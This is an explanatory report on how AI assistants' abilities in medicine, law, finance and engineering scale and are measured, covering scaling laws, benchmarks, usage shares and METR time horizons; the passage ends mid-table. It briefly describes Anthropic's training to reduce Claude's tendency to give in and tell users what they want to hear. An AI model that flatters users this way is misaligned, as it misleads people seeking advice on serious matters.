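# AI assistants in medicine, law, finance and engineering: how capability scales and what evaluations say about safe use

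## What is being scaled, measured and claimed?

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that predicts what comes next in a text. People now ask these assistants questions they might otherwise take to a doctor, lawyer, accountant or engineer, and the companies behind them claim professional-level ability in many such fields. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how models improve and how researchers test them. It also requires separating several different claims that people tend to treat as one.

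### From text prediction to an assistant

Training begins with a very large collection of text, which developers split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers don't set out to teach the model pharmacology at this stage, but some knowledge of pharmacology helps it predict the next word of a pharmacology textbook, so the adjustments favor parameters that capture this knowledge.

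The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an adviser. Given a question about a rash, it may continue with three more questions about rashes, as a web forum would. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on feedback. People or other models grade its answers, and training makes the higher-graded ones more likely. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one such round, intended to make Claude less likely to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic created artificial relationship dilemmas in which the person pushes back, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. It then stress-tested the new model, Claude Opus 4.7, on real conversations that earlier versions had handled badly. On relationship questions,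 Opus 4.7 gave in about half as often as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new training data.

Some tasks can be scored without a judge. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, learned to reason by producing groups of answers to the same problem, which fixed rules then scored. This works well for programming because a computer can check many times over whether a program passes its tests. Nobody has an equally easy way to check a legal opinion or a treatment plan.

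An AI assistant is a model plus the standing instructions, search, tools and safety filters that a company adds to it. For systems that take actions, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the sum of a model and a harness, the code that builds each prompt, calls the tools, keeps track of the work and loops until the task is done. A test score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and the same model may do better or worse in another.

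### The scaling formula

Developers track the first stage of training using the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and the model's loss is the average of this over a large body of text. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

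*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly, as a power law, when developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computing power, with trends that hold over more than six orders of magnitude. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that developers make the best use of a given computing budget when they increase parameters and text in equal proportion. The paper's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same computing power on 300 billion tokens.

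The basic scaling law comes from the 2022 paper, which fitted it to the final losses of a large set of training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, a and b are positive constants, which researchers find by fitting the formula to the runs.

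If a company doubles N and leaves D unchanged, only the middle term shrinks, and the loss cannot go below E + B/D^b however large N becomes. The gains are also small in absolute terms. In Kaplan and colleagues' simpler fit, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 when data is ample. A loss of 2.00 would fall to 1.90, which raises the geometric mean probability assigned to the right token from about 13.5% to 15%.

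The formula's constants are less certain than its shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the 2022 data and got substantially different estimates; the published ones fit the reconstructed data poorly. The bigger problem for medicine or law is that L is an average over all kinds of text, with no separate term for a field such as tax law. A company could therefore forecast L to two decimal places without being able to predict how often its model will misread a contract.

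### Three kinds of test

Researchers therefore test models directly in each domain using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The oldest kind consists of exam questions with fixed answers. To give an invented but typical example, which of these drugs should a doctor not prescribe for arthritis in a pregnant patient: (a) prednisolone, (b) methotrexate, (c) hydroxychloroquine or (d) paracetamol? The answer is (b), and a computer can mark it by comparing one letter. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but the model gets every fact about the patient that matters and four options, one of which must be right. By the end of 2025, the leading models had met or passed the human baseline on MMLU, a long-running exam across many subjects, according to Stanford HAI. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score near the top, so that it no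 longer separates them.

Open-ended questions, which have many good answers, need a different scoring rule. Suppose a tenant writes that the landlord has kept the deposit for two months without explanation, and asks what to do. Lawyers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. An answer might gain a point for asking where the tenant lives, since the deadline for returning the deposit depends on it, gain another for suggesting a written demand, and lose points for citing a statute that does not exist. A person or, more often, another model checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points. The score therefore depends on the answer, the criteria the lawyers thought to include, and the grader.

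In the most demanding tests, the model gets tools and a job with many steps. It might receive three years of a company's accounts and a spreadsheet program, with instructions to value the company and write a two-page memo for an investment committee. An engineering test might give it a bug report and use automatic checks to decide whether its repair works. Small error rates add up over many steps. If a job has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, with no chance to go back and correct mistakes, it finishes without a mistake only about two times in three. A good harness lets the model go back, which is one reason the test set-up affects the score so much.

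### How much people use assistants in these domains

The most detailed independent count of ChatGPT use is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of their conversations. The published analysis covers 3.4 million conversations. OpenAI released its own topic counts for consumer requests in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), and Rijo (2026) examined the data in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. An earlier OpenAI report on health reached the public through press articles, including The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*. Anthropic examined about 639,000 Claude conversations and identified the roughly 6% in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

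| Domain | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10.2% as the main subject; 22% on a wider count that includes emotional support | US panel's ChatGPT conversations, July 2025 to June 2026 | Rutgers University |
| Health | Over 5% | ChatGPT messages worldwide, report of January 2026 | The Decoder |
| Own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation | About 4% | US panel's ChatGPT conversations, July 2025 to June 2026 | Rutgers University |
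| Personal finance, guidance only | About 0.6% | Claude conversations, March and April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 4.6% | Consumer ChatGPT requests, September 2026 | Rijo |

These rows are hard to compare because some count conversations and others count single messages, and the finance row excludes people who only wanted a fact. The technical share has fallen from 13.5% in July 2024, but much of the missing work has probably moved to business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenAI's figures exclude. Financial questions are also seasonal. 凤凰网's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026) reported from Anthropic's data that Claude had eight times as many conversations about tax on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May.

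Surveys show a similar pattern in health. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of Americans used AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024, according to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a news report from June 2026. Anthropic found people asking about serious matters, including medication doses, infant care, immigration routes and credit card debt. A Stanford group with a separate sample of Claude conversations reportedly classed nearly a quarter of those on legal and financial guidance as high-stakes. That figure comes from a vendor's blog, Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, and Claude did the classifying. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when Claude has to judge every conversation, it will do so even with little evidence.

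### Four claims that people run together

If someone with flu asks an assistant whether they can take paracetamol with a cold remedy, "the assistant is good at medicine" could mean at least four things.

It could mean that the model can state the facts correctly, for example that adults should ordinarily take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours and that many cold remedies contain it. Exam questions test this fairly well.

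It could mean that the assistant can do the task. The assistant would have to ask what the person has taken and when, add up the doses, consider liver disease, and give a clear answer. Rubrics and multi-step tests come closer to measuring this, and OpenAI makes this kind of claim when it claims professional-standard output. Whether a test measures the ability named in its title (its construct validity) is a separate question.

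Or it could mean that people do better with the assistant, so that those who ask it take safer doses than those who read the packet or ring a pharmacist. Establishing this takes a comparison between groups of people, not just a test of the model, because a person may forget to mention the cold remedy or misread the reply. Stanford HAI notes that most widely used benchmarks involve no people at all. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for such a comparison, because someone given a confident wrong answer may still find it helpful. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Transcripts are not enough either, since Anthropic concedes that it cannot measure from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

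Finally, it could mean that the assistant is safe to deploy. This claim covers everyone who will use it, including someone who has deliberately taken too much paracetamol. It depends on the filters, how bad the errors are, and whether anybody catches them. It also depends on how many people use the assistant. OpenAI's health report put daily use for health questions at 40 million people. (The Decoder describes them as Americans; Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* doesn't specify a country.) If bad answers harmed one in ten thousand of them, that would be 4,000 people a day, even though most benchmarks would score the assistant as nearly perfect. Users may not catch many of the errors either. In the political conversations that Rutgers University studied, people asked for evidence in only 0.22% of cases and brought in an outside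 source in 0.36%, though health conversations may differ.

Each of the four claims can sometimes hold without the one before it. An assistant with a search tool can help people with facts that its model never learned, and one that refuses every question about doses may do little harm while being useless. Safety also depends on what help people could get otherwise. Anthropic says that it did not design Claude to provide medical guidance, yet it found that people told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. For them, the fair comparison may be with no advice at all, so an assistant could leave them better off even with an error rate that no clinic would accept.

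## Do scaling laws predict what an assistant can do in a given domain?

Scaling laws only partly predict what an assistant can do in a given domain. Developers can forecast a large model's loss quite well from small models. Most of the difficulty is in converting loss to accuracy, though under good conditions developers can forecast a model's score on a particular benchmark to within a few percentage points. Most of these forecasts are for models that have completed only the first stage of training and are tested on short questions with fixed answers, which is very different from the work of a doctor or a lawyer.

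### From computing power to a test score

Developers usually predict a model's test accuracy in two steps. They first train a series of small models with increasing amounts of computing power, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and fit the scaling formula to their losses to predict the loss of a much larger model. They then plot existing models' losses against their accuracy on a test, fit a curve, and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) did this for MMLU, a multi-subject exam, with 255 small models. The curve also held for open models from other developers that were not used to fit it.

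The curve is usually a sigmoid, an S-shape, because accuracy can't rise above 100% or fall below zero. To take an invented example, suppose accuracy in a domain follows

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(L0 − L)))

L is the model's loss, and L0 is the loss at which the model gets half of that domain's questions right. Harder domains have a lower L0.

| Loss L | Domain with L0 = 1.95 | Domain with L0 = 1.80 |
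|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2.00 | 27% | 2% |
| 1.90 | 73% | 12% |
| 1.80 | 95% | 50% |

When the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90, accuracy rises from 27% to 73% in the easier domain and from 2% to 12% in the harder one. Users would notice a large improvement in the first domain and very little in the second. So a good loss forecast is of little use without the domain's L0, and the only way to find L0 is to test models in that domain.

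Small models give a poor estimate of L0 in domains where they do badly. Suppose the best small model has a loss of 2.00 and answers 2 questions out of 100 correctly. That is the expected score if L0 is 1.80. If L0 is 1.85, the expected score is about 5, and a 100-question test can't reliably distinguish 2 from 5. But at a loss of 1.90, the predicted accuracy is 12% if L0 is 1.80 and 27% if it is 1.85. Small errors in the loss forecast also produce larger errors in predicted accuracy. If L0 is 1.85, missing the loss by 0.02, or about 1%, changes the predicted accuracy by 7 to 9 points.

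Real models also don't all lie on one curve relating loss to task performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in how well they do tasks.

One partial remedy is to measure loss on a domain's own questions instead of general text. Held and colleagues did this for four groups of MMLU subjects, and the gaps between groups shrank as computing power grew. With one training dataset of filtered web pages, loss on the humanities (the group that includes law) started 21% worse than on science and technology and ended 12% worse. Loss on the group that includes health and business started 4% worse and caught up. With another dataset, richer in academic work and public legal documents, loss on the humanities started 29% worse and ended within 5%.

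This is some evidence that models improve in the professional domains together as they scale, but it is weak evidence about accuracy, because two domains with the same loss can have very different values of L0. The groups are also broad (law is grouped with philosophy), and the largest training budget was 10^20 FLOPs, a thousandth of what some open research models now use.

### How often the curve fits

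*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which an earlier project had tested its models. On 18 of them (39%), accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, accuracy fell with scale, changed direction, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The share of tasks that could ever be forecast may be higher than 39%, because Lourie and colleagues counted tasks where performance stayed flat and then rose sharply as irregular, even where a sigmoid described them well. Both invented domains above might therefore have been counted as failures. They counted this way because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat end.

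More troublingly, the researchers also found that small changes to the set-up altered the trend itself. One such change was the text on which they measured the loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on a mixed collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a short scene, the same switch made a difference between the two training collections appear or vanish.

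Two projects could also find different trends on the same task. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell with scale in one project but improved smoothly in the other. The projects used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. One project found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Held and colleagues attribute much of this to how researchers ask the questions. When models picked a lettered option on MMLU, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss, but accuracy reached 82.0%. When models scored the text of each answer without seeing the options listed, scale explained 68%, but accuracy peaked at 57.7%. With a format that showed the options and scored letter and text together, scale explained 61% and accuracy reached 81.3%.

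This reply is fair but incomplete. A model's knowledge of pharmacology presumably doesn't depend on whether a test's answer options are lettered, so some of the irregularity must come from the measurement. Lourie and colleagues also allow for this, and claim only that the laws are unreliable under current practice. But a forecaster still has to find a format that gives predictable results, and check it again for each new test.

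### Three ways to forecast better

The simplest alternative is to leave the loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to computing power:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants the researchers fitted for each benchmark. If α were 0.3, ten times the computing power would halve −ln Q, which would raise Q from 50% to about 71%. Another factor of ten would raise it to about 84%.

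Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Their scaling law, fitted to the smaller runs, directly predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The error was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. In a separate comparison, two-step forecasts, which predict loss and then convert it to accuracy, had about three times the error of the direct law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the conversion magnifying errors in the predicted loss.

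A developer who keeps the same recipe and the same mix of training text can roughly predict how a model several times larger will score on a familiar test. The scaling law doesn't carry over to a different mix. When the researchers trained on C4 alone, their models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, whatever the law for the richer mix would have predicted. By the same logic, a company that doubled the share of court judgments in its training text would need a new fit to predict scores on legal questions. The researchers also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the law can't predict performance on a task until some model that developers can afford to train begins to succeed at it.

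*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces formulas with a small neural network, NeuNeu, trained on the training histories of other language models. Lourie and Cho are among the colleagues, so the method comes partly from the critics themselves. NeuNeu takes a model's accuracy during the first 20% of its training run, plus the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts accuracy for the rest of the run. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves, the S-shaped curves in the example above.

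Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying them with the true future loss. All of the curves' error therefore came from converting loss into accuracy, which directly shows that this is the weak step. On MMLU, the logistic curves were off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 3.9 for guessing the average accuracy of earlier models.

NeuNeu also worked on tasks and model families that were absent from its own training, including models of up to 12 billion parameters. Given the early part of two training runs, it predicted which would end up performing better 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the logistic curves. But it needs data from a run that has already begun, so it can't predict a model's performance before training starts. It has also only forecast scores on tasks with a fixed set of answers. An error of 2 points is less impressive than it sounds when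 small models' scores vary so little that guessing the average is off by only 4.

Neither method handles the invented domain where L0 is 1.80 and small models get almost nothing right. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by making the test easier. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, or the whole solution with some of its words masked, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as using a larger model. They could therefore fit one law to model size and help together, and use it to predict how a large model would perform without help.

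A forecast based only on models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs came within 3 points of the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power. That model scored 25.9%, and an ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the forecasting method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Some of those model families had gone through later training, so this method is the most relevant of the three to assistants. But the researchers predicted the largest model in a family from smaller models that the developer had trained in the same way, and developers usually change how they train a new generation. The simpler hints also need a correct worked solution for every problem. Competition mathematics has such solutions, but experts would first have to agree on one for a disputed diagnosis or an untested contract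 clause.

### Facts that are rare in the training text

A single score for medicine or law also mixes common knowledge with obscure knowledge, which models acquire at different rates. Training adjusts the parameters a little each time a fact appears, so a fact in a million documents gets far more adjustments than a fact in ten. Between those ten adjustments, training on other text changes the same parameters.

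The average loss barely changes when a model learns a rare fact. Suppose the words stating one unusual drug interaction make up a ten-millionth of the text, and the model's loss on them falls from 5 to 0. The average loss drops by 0.0000005. The interaction may be the only fact that matters to a patient taking both drugs, but the drop is too small to show up in any loss forecast.

Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned the person or thing it was about. Within the BLOOM model family, accuracy on rare facts rose by a roughly constant amount each time model size grew by the same factor, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models often need disproportionately more data to learn rare facts than common ones.

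Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, turned this into a scaling law. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked automatically whether the references were real. Quality followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of the model's size plus the logarithm of the number of publications on the topic. Model size and number of publications explained 60% of the variation in quality among 16 open models. Ten times as many publications added about 0.08 to the quality score, which runs from 0 to 1.

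Smith and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to store more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. Only facts that appear often in training leave a trace strong enough to stand out from the interference. They present this as motivation for their formula, not as proof of it. The number of publications is also only a rough stand-in for what the training text contained.

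Newer evidence suggests that rare facts may not simply be learned late. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test for storage, the researchers gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test for recall, they asked about the fact in several other ways.

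GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. For the leading models, storage differed by only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts, but recall often differed by more than 25. More pretraining may therefore add little for facts like these. But facts from Wikipedia are an easy case, because developers almost certainly train on it. A town's rules on rental deposits or the dosing of a drug that a few hundred people take may well be missing altogether.

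### What later training and longer reasoning add

Almost all the forecasts above cover only pretraining. The later training that turns a model into an assistant includes reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts at a task more likely. This takes additional computing power that the pretraining formula doesn't include. Two companies could start from identical pretrained models and finish with quite different assistants.

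Reinforcement learning also has scaling laws, but they don't yet predict far beyond the observed training runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines one in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time the computing power for this stage doubles, and another in which performance eventually levels off. Both fitted the observed runs very closely. Predictions for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the computing power of those runs, while predictions for coding and planning were more variable because the training was noisy. By comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues extrapolated a thousandfold for pretraining.

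The effect is probably also uneven across domains. Developers can run reinforcement learning cheaply and for long periods only where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. A pretraining forecast will therefore probably underestimate ability more in software engineering than in law, and the convergence between subjects that Held and colleagues saw may not survive later training. A pretraining curve also can't show how much skill in mathematics carries over to legal argument.

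Accuracy also depends on how much computation a model uses to answer a question. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Krajewski and colleagues let models make several attempts at programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, and rose faster for models with more training. Extra attempts are less useful when the user cannot tell which answer is right, as is usually the case for a person asking about chest pain.

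Performance also depends on the material in the prompt. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) modeled performance as the product of two factors, one for the computing power used in training and one for the length of relevant material in the prompt. Because the factors multiply, extra training helps little when the prompt lacks what the task needs. They fitted the formula to versions of Llama 2, an older open model, on arithmetic, common sense and translation. The fit was close, with average errors of 1.0, 3.7 and 0.7 points respectively, but the formula was off by 26 points on common sense for one small model from another family.

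An assistant that searches the web before answering adds what it finds to its own prompt, so a forecaster would have to hold the search tool constant, as well as the reasoning time and the number of attempts.

### Professional work and the missing figures

None of these methods has yet forecast how well an assistant will do a professional's job in medicine, law, finance or engineering. MMLU includes questions from several of these fields, and Krajewski and colleagues used short programming exercises, which are a small part of software engineering. In medicine, *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) transfers a scaling law from ordinary web text to hospital discharge summaries, and also predicts how noise in patients' vital signs changes the scaling of models that forecast deaths in hospital. It estimates one exponent of the clinical scaling law to within 3%. That could help a hospital decide how much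 data to collect, but a lower loss on discharge summaries doesn't show that a model can make sound clinical decisions.

The closest thing to a scaling law for professional work comes from occupations related to these four fields. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 models. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and evaluating vendor contracts. Experienced professionals graded the results on a seven-point scale.

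On analytical and writing tasks, the models' unaided answers improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The best models averaged above 6, while people working alone averaged 3.5. People working with a model averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models handed in worse work than the model produced by itself.

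Pay may explain a little of this, since a grade of 5 already earned the full bonus, but it can't explain why people with access to grade-6 answers ended up at 4.3. They may have given the model poorer instructions than the researchers did, or edited good drafts badly. People took about 8% less time for each year of model progress, but Merali could not clearly distinguish the contribution of computing power from zero. The participants used plain text chat with few tools, so the result may not hold for current assistants that can do the whole job in a spreadsheet.

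Merali's result fits a warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that scaling laws predict technical measures, not value to users. The report gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though the model had improved technically about as much as scaling laws implied.

Outsiders lack the figures to attempt a forecast for today's leading assistants. The makers of closed models don't disclose parameter counts, so Smith and colleagues had to leave those models out of their main fit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tries to estimate the counts from how many obscure facts a model can recall. Calderon and colleagues had no access to the leading models' weights or training data, so they tested storage through the models' answers. Without the training data, outsiders can't tell how much case law or clinical text a model was trained on, which is what a forecast for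 one domain would need most.

The companies have these figures and have used them. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Everyone else has to wait for a model's release, then measure its scores in each domain or its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time.

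## How much does capability differ between domains, and how fast does each improve?

Models that do well in one domain usually do well in others, so a single general ability explains much of the difference between them. But the same model can be much better at some kinds of work than at others. In 2025, the best models could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a person an hour and a half. On tasks that required clicking through ordinary software, they reached the same success rate only when the task would take a person a minute or two. Researchers have tracked how fast models improve in software, mathematics and a few other areas, but the main measures don't provide comparable rates of improvement for medicine, law or finance.

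### How far benchmarks agree

The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch then sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One sentence in its methods swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.)

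If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind means that two models picked at random swap order about one time in five when you switch benchmarks. Between benchmarks of different kinds, where the correlation is 0.68, they swap about one time in four. So most of the disagreement between different kinds of benchmark also occurs between benchmarks of the same kind.

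This is good evidence for a general ability, but a correlation of 0.73 means that a model's rank on one benchmark explains only about half of the variation in its rank on another. Models of similar ability are also the most likely to switch order from one benchmark to another, and those are the models a hospital or law firm would be choosing between.

Epoch warns that the range of model release dates also matters. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and different tests could easily rank those differently. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common.

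Rank correlation also ignores how high the scores are. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on tax questions, and 30%, 20% and 10% on contract questions. The rank correlation is 1, but even the best model gets most contract questions wrong. Epoch had no category for medicine, law or finance, so its figures can't show how closely scores in those domains track scores in mathematics or coding.

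### A general index and its domain versions

Because benchmarks agree this well, Epoch combines them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Forecasters use the same S-shaped curve to convert loss to accuracy, with loss in place of capability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, Epoch found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year.

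To make a version of its capability index for one domain, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty (D) and slope (α) from the general fit and finds the capability (C) that best fits the model's scores on only that domain's benchmarks. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Epoch's documentation describes versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity because the general pool had almost none, and it would probably have to do something similar for law or medicine.

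The domain versions can't show which domain is improving faster. The formula is equivalent to setting the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures) equal to α(C − D). Suppose that in one year the models' general capability rises by 10 points, while their log-odds rise by 2 on mathematics benchmarks and by 1 on legal ones. Because the general fit gives each model a single C, the faster gain in mathematics appears as a steeper slope α, 0.2 compared with 0.1 for law. Epoch then refits C for each domain using those slopes. Mathematical capability rises by 2/0.2 = 10 points and legal capability by 1/0.1 = 10 points, even though the log-odds rose twice as much in mathematics.

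The domain versions can show whether one model is unusually good at something compared with its rivals. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. At 14 points a year, the 6-point gap between Astra's two domain scores equals about five months of progress, and Fable's 3-point lead over Astra in software engineering equals less than three months.

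These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. In one Epoch dataset, the older GPT-5.5 Pro has a general score of 161.3, with a 90% interval from 158.4 to 170.3. Scores also change between editions because Epoch fits all the data jointly, so a new result for one model can change another's score. A comparison between domains should therefore take every number from the same edition, as Lee's does.

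A high score on the index also doesn't mean that a model works like a competent employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the index's top two, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, with the length of a task counted in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve:

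log-odds of success = β × log2(h / t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model succeeds half the time. If β is 0.6, roughly the average in METR's original work, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The horizon measures the time a person would need, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter on the tasks it completes.

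Nearly all the original tasks came from software and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and a way to estimate how long the tasks take people. Where METR had results for individual tasks or for easy and hard subsets, it estimated both h and β. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed a β of 0.6 and found the h that would produce that score. It excluded benchmarks from the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because task length is then too weakly related to difficulty.

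| Area | 50% time horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, software, competitive programming | About 50 to 200 minutes, in some cases more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop software | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

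A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so if horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind software, as METR describes it. Differences in growth rates matter more in the long run. If two areas start level and one doubles every 3 months while the other doubles every 20, they will be about 50-fold apart after 20 months.

The computer-use gap may have had little to do with how well models understood the work. The OSWorld benchmark paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An assistant could know which box to fill in on an insurance form and still click the wrong spot. But METR doubted that clicking explained the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read the page's underlying structure.

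METR cautions that each benchmark's result is noisy. Some of the human times were rough estimates. A METR researcher timed himself on one set of mathematics problems, and for another he estimated how a test-taker should divide a three-hour exam. METR notes that the benchmarks leave out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. So the July 2025 results show that horizons can differ enormously between kinds of work, but not where a nurse's or a solicitor's work would fall.

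### Estimates from 2026

METR's later estimates are for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They rose quickly, and so did the uncertainty.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, estimate from before the January 2026 task suite | About 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, estimate from early 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

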